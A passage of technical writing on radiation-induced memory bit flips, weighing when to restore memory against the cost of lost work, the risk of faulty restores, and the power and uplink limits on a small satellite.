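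A program trained to weigh the risk of an error against the work at stake cut the loss by 54% while acting after only 17% of events. When an error would have wasted at least 1,000 node-hours, the program acted after 93% of events. The memory logs date from 2014 to 2016 and the job logs come from a later machine, so the exact savings may not carry over. But the comparison shows that the best response depends strongly on R and D.

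Restoring memory can also introduce errors. Martin and George warn that an ECC scrubber may change a correct bit when a strike flips three bits. *A Survey of FPGA-Based Robotic Computing* warns that reloading without checking can write errors into memory. Berg and colleagues consider this risk insignificant based on heavy-ion tests, which are stronger evidence than the survey's general warning.

If a restore has probability q of failing and leaving a critical error until the next scheduled reload, its average loss rises from R to R + qDL. For the cloud filter, DL is 204 images, so restoring after every flip loses more images than it saves if more than about one restore in 770 fails this way. Running a CRC immediately after each reload avoids most of this added loss, because the satellite can try again at once.

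Frequent restores also use power. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) recommends less frequent scrubbing for missions with little power to spare. Contact time is a tighter limit if the satellite has no golden copy on board. At the Jason-2 rate, SpIRIT's 2.5 million INT8 weights would gain nine or ten flips a day. Replacing a block of 1,000 weights after each flip would take about a tenth of the satellite's 100 KB daily uplink. If only 1% of the flips were critical, replacing just those blocks would take about a thousandth of the uplink. The operator could log every flip, send replacements for the critical ones first and leave the rest until the uplink has room.
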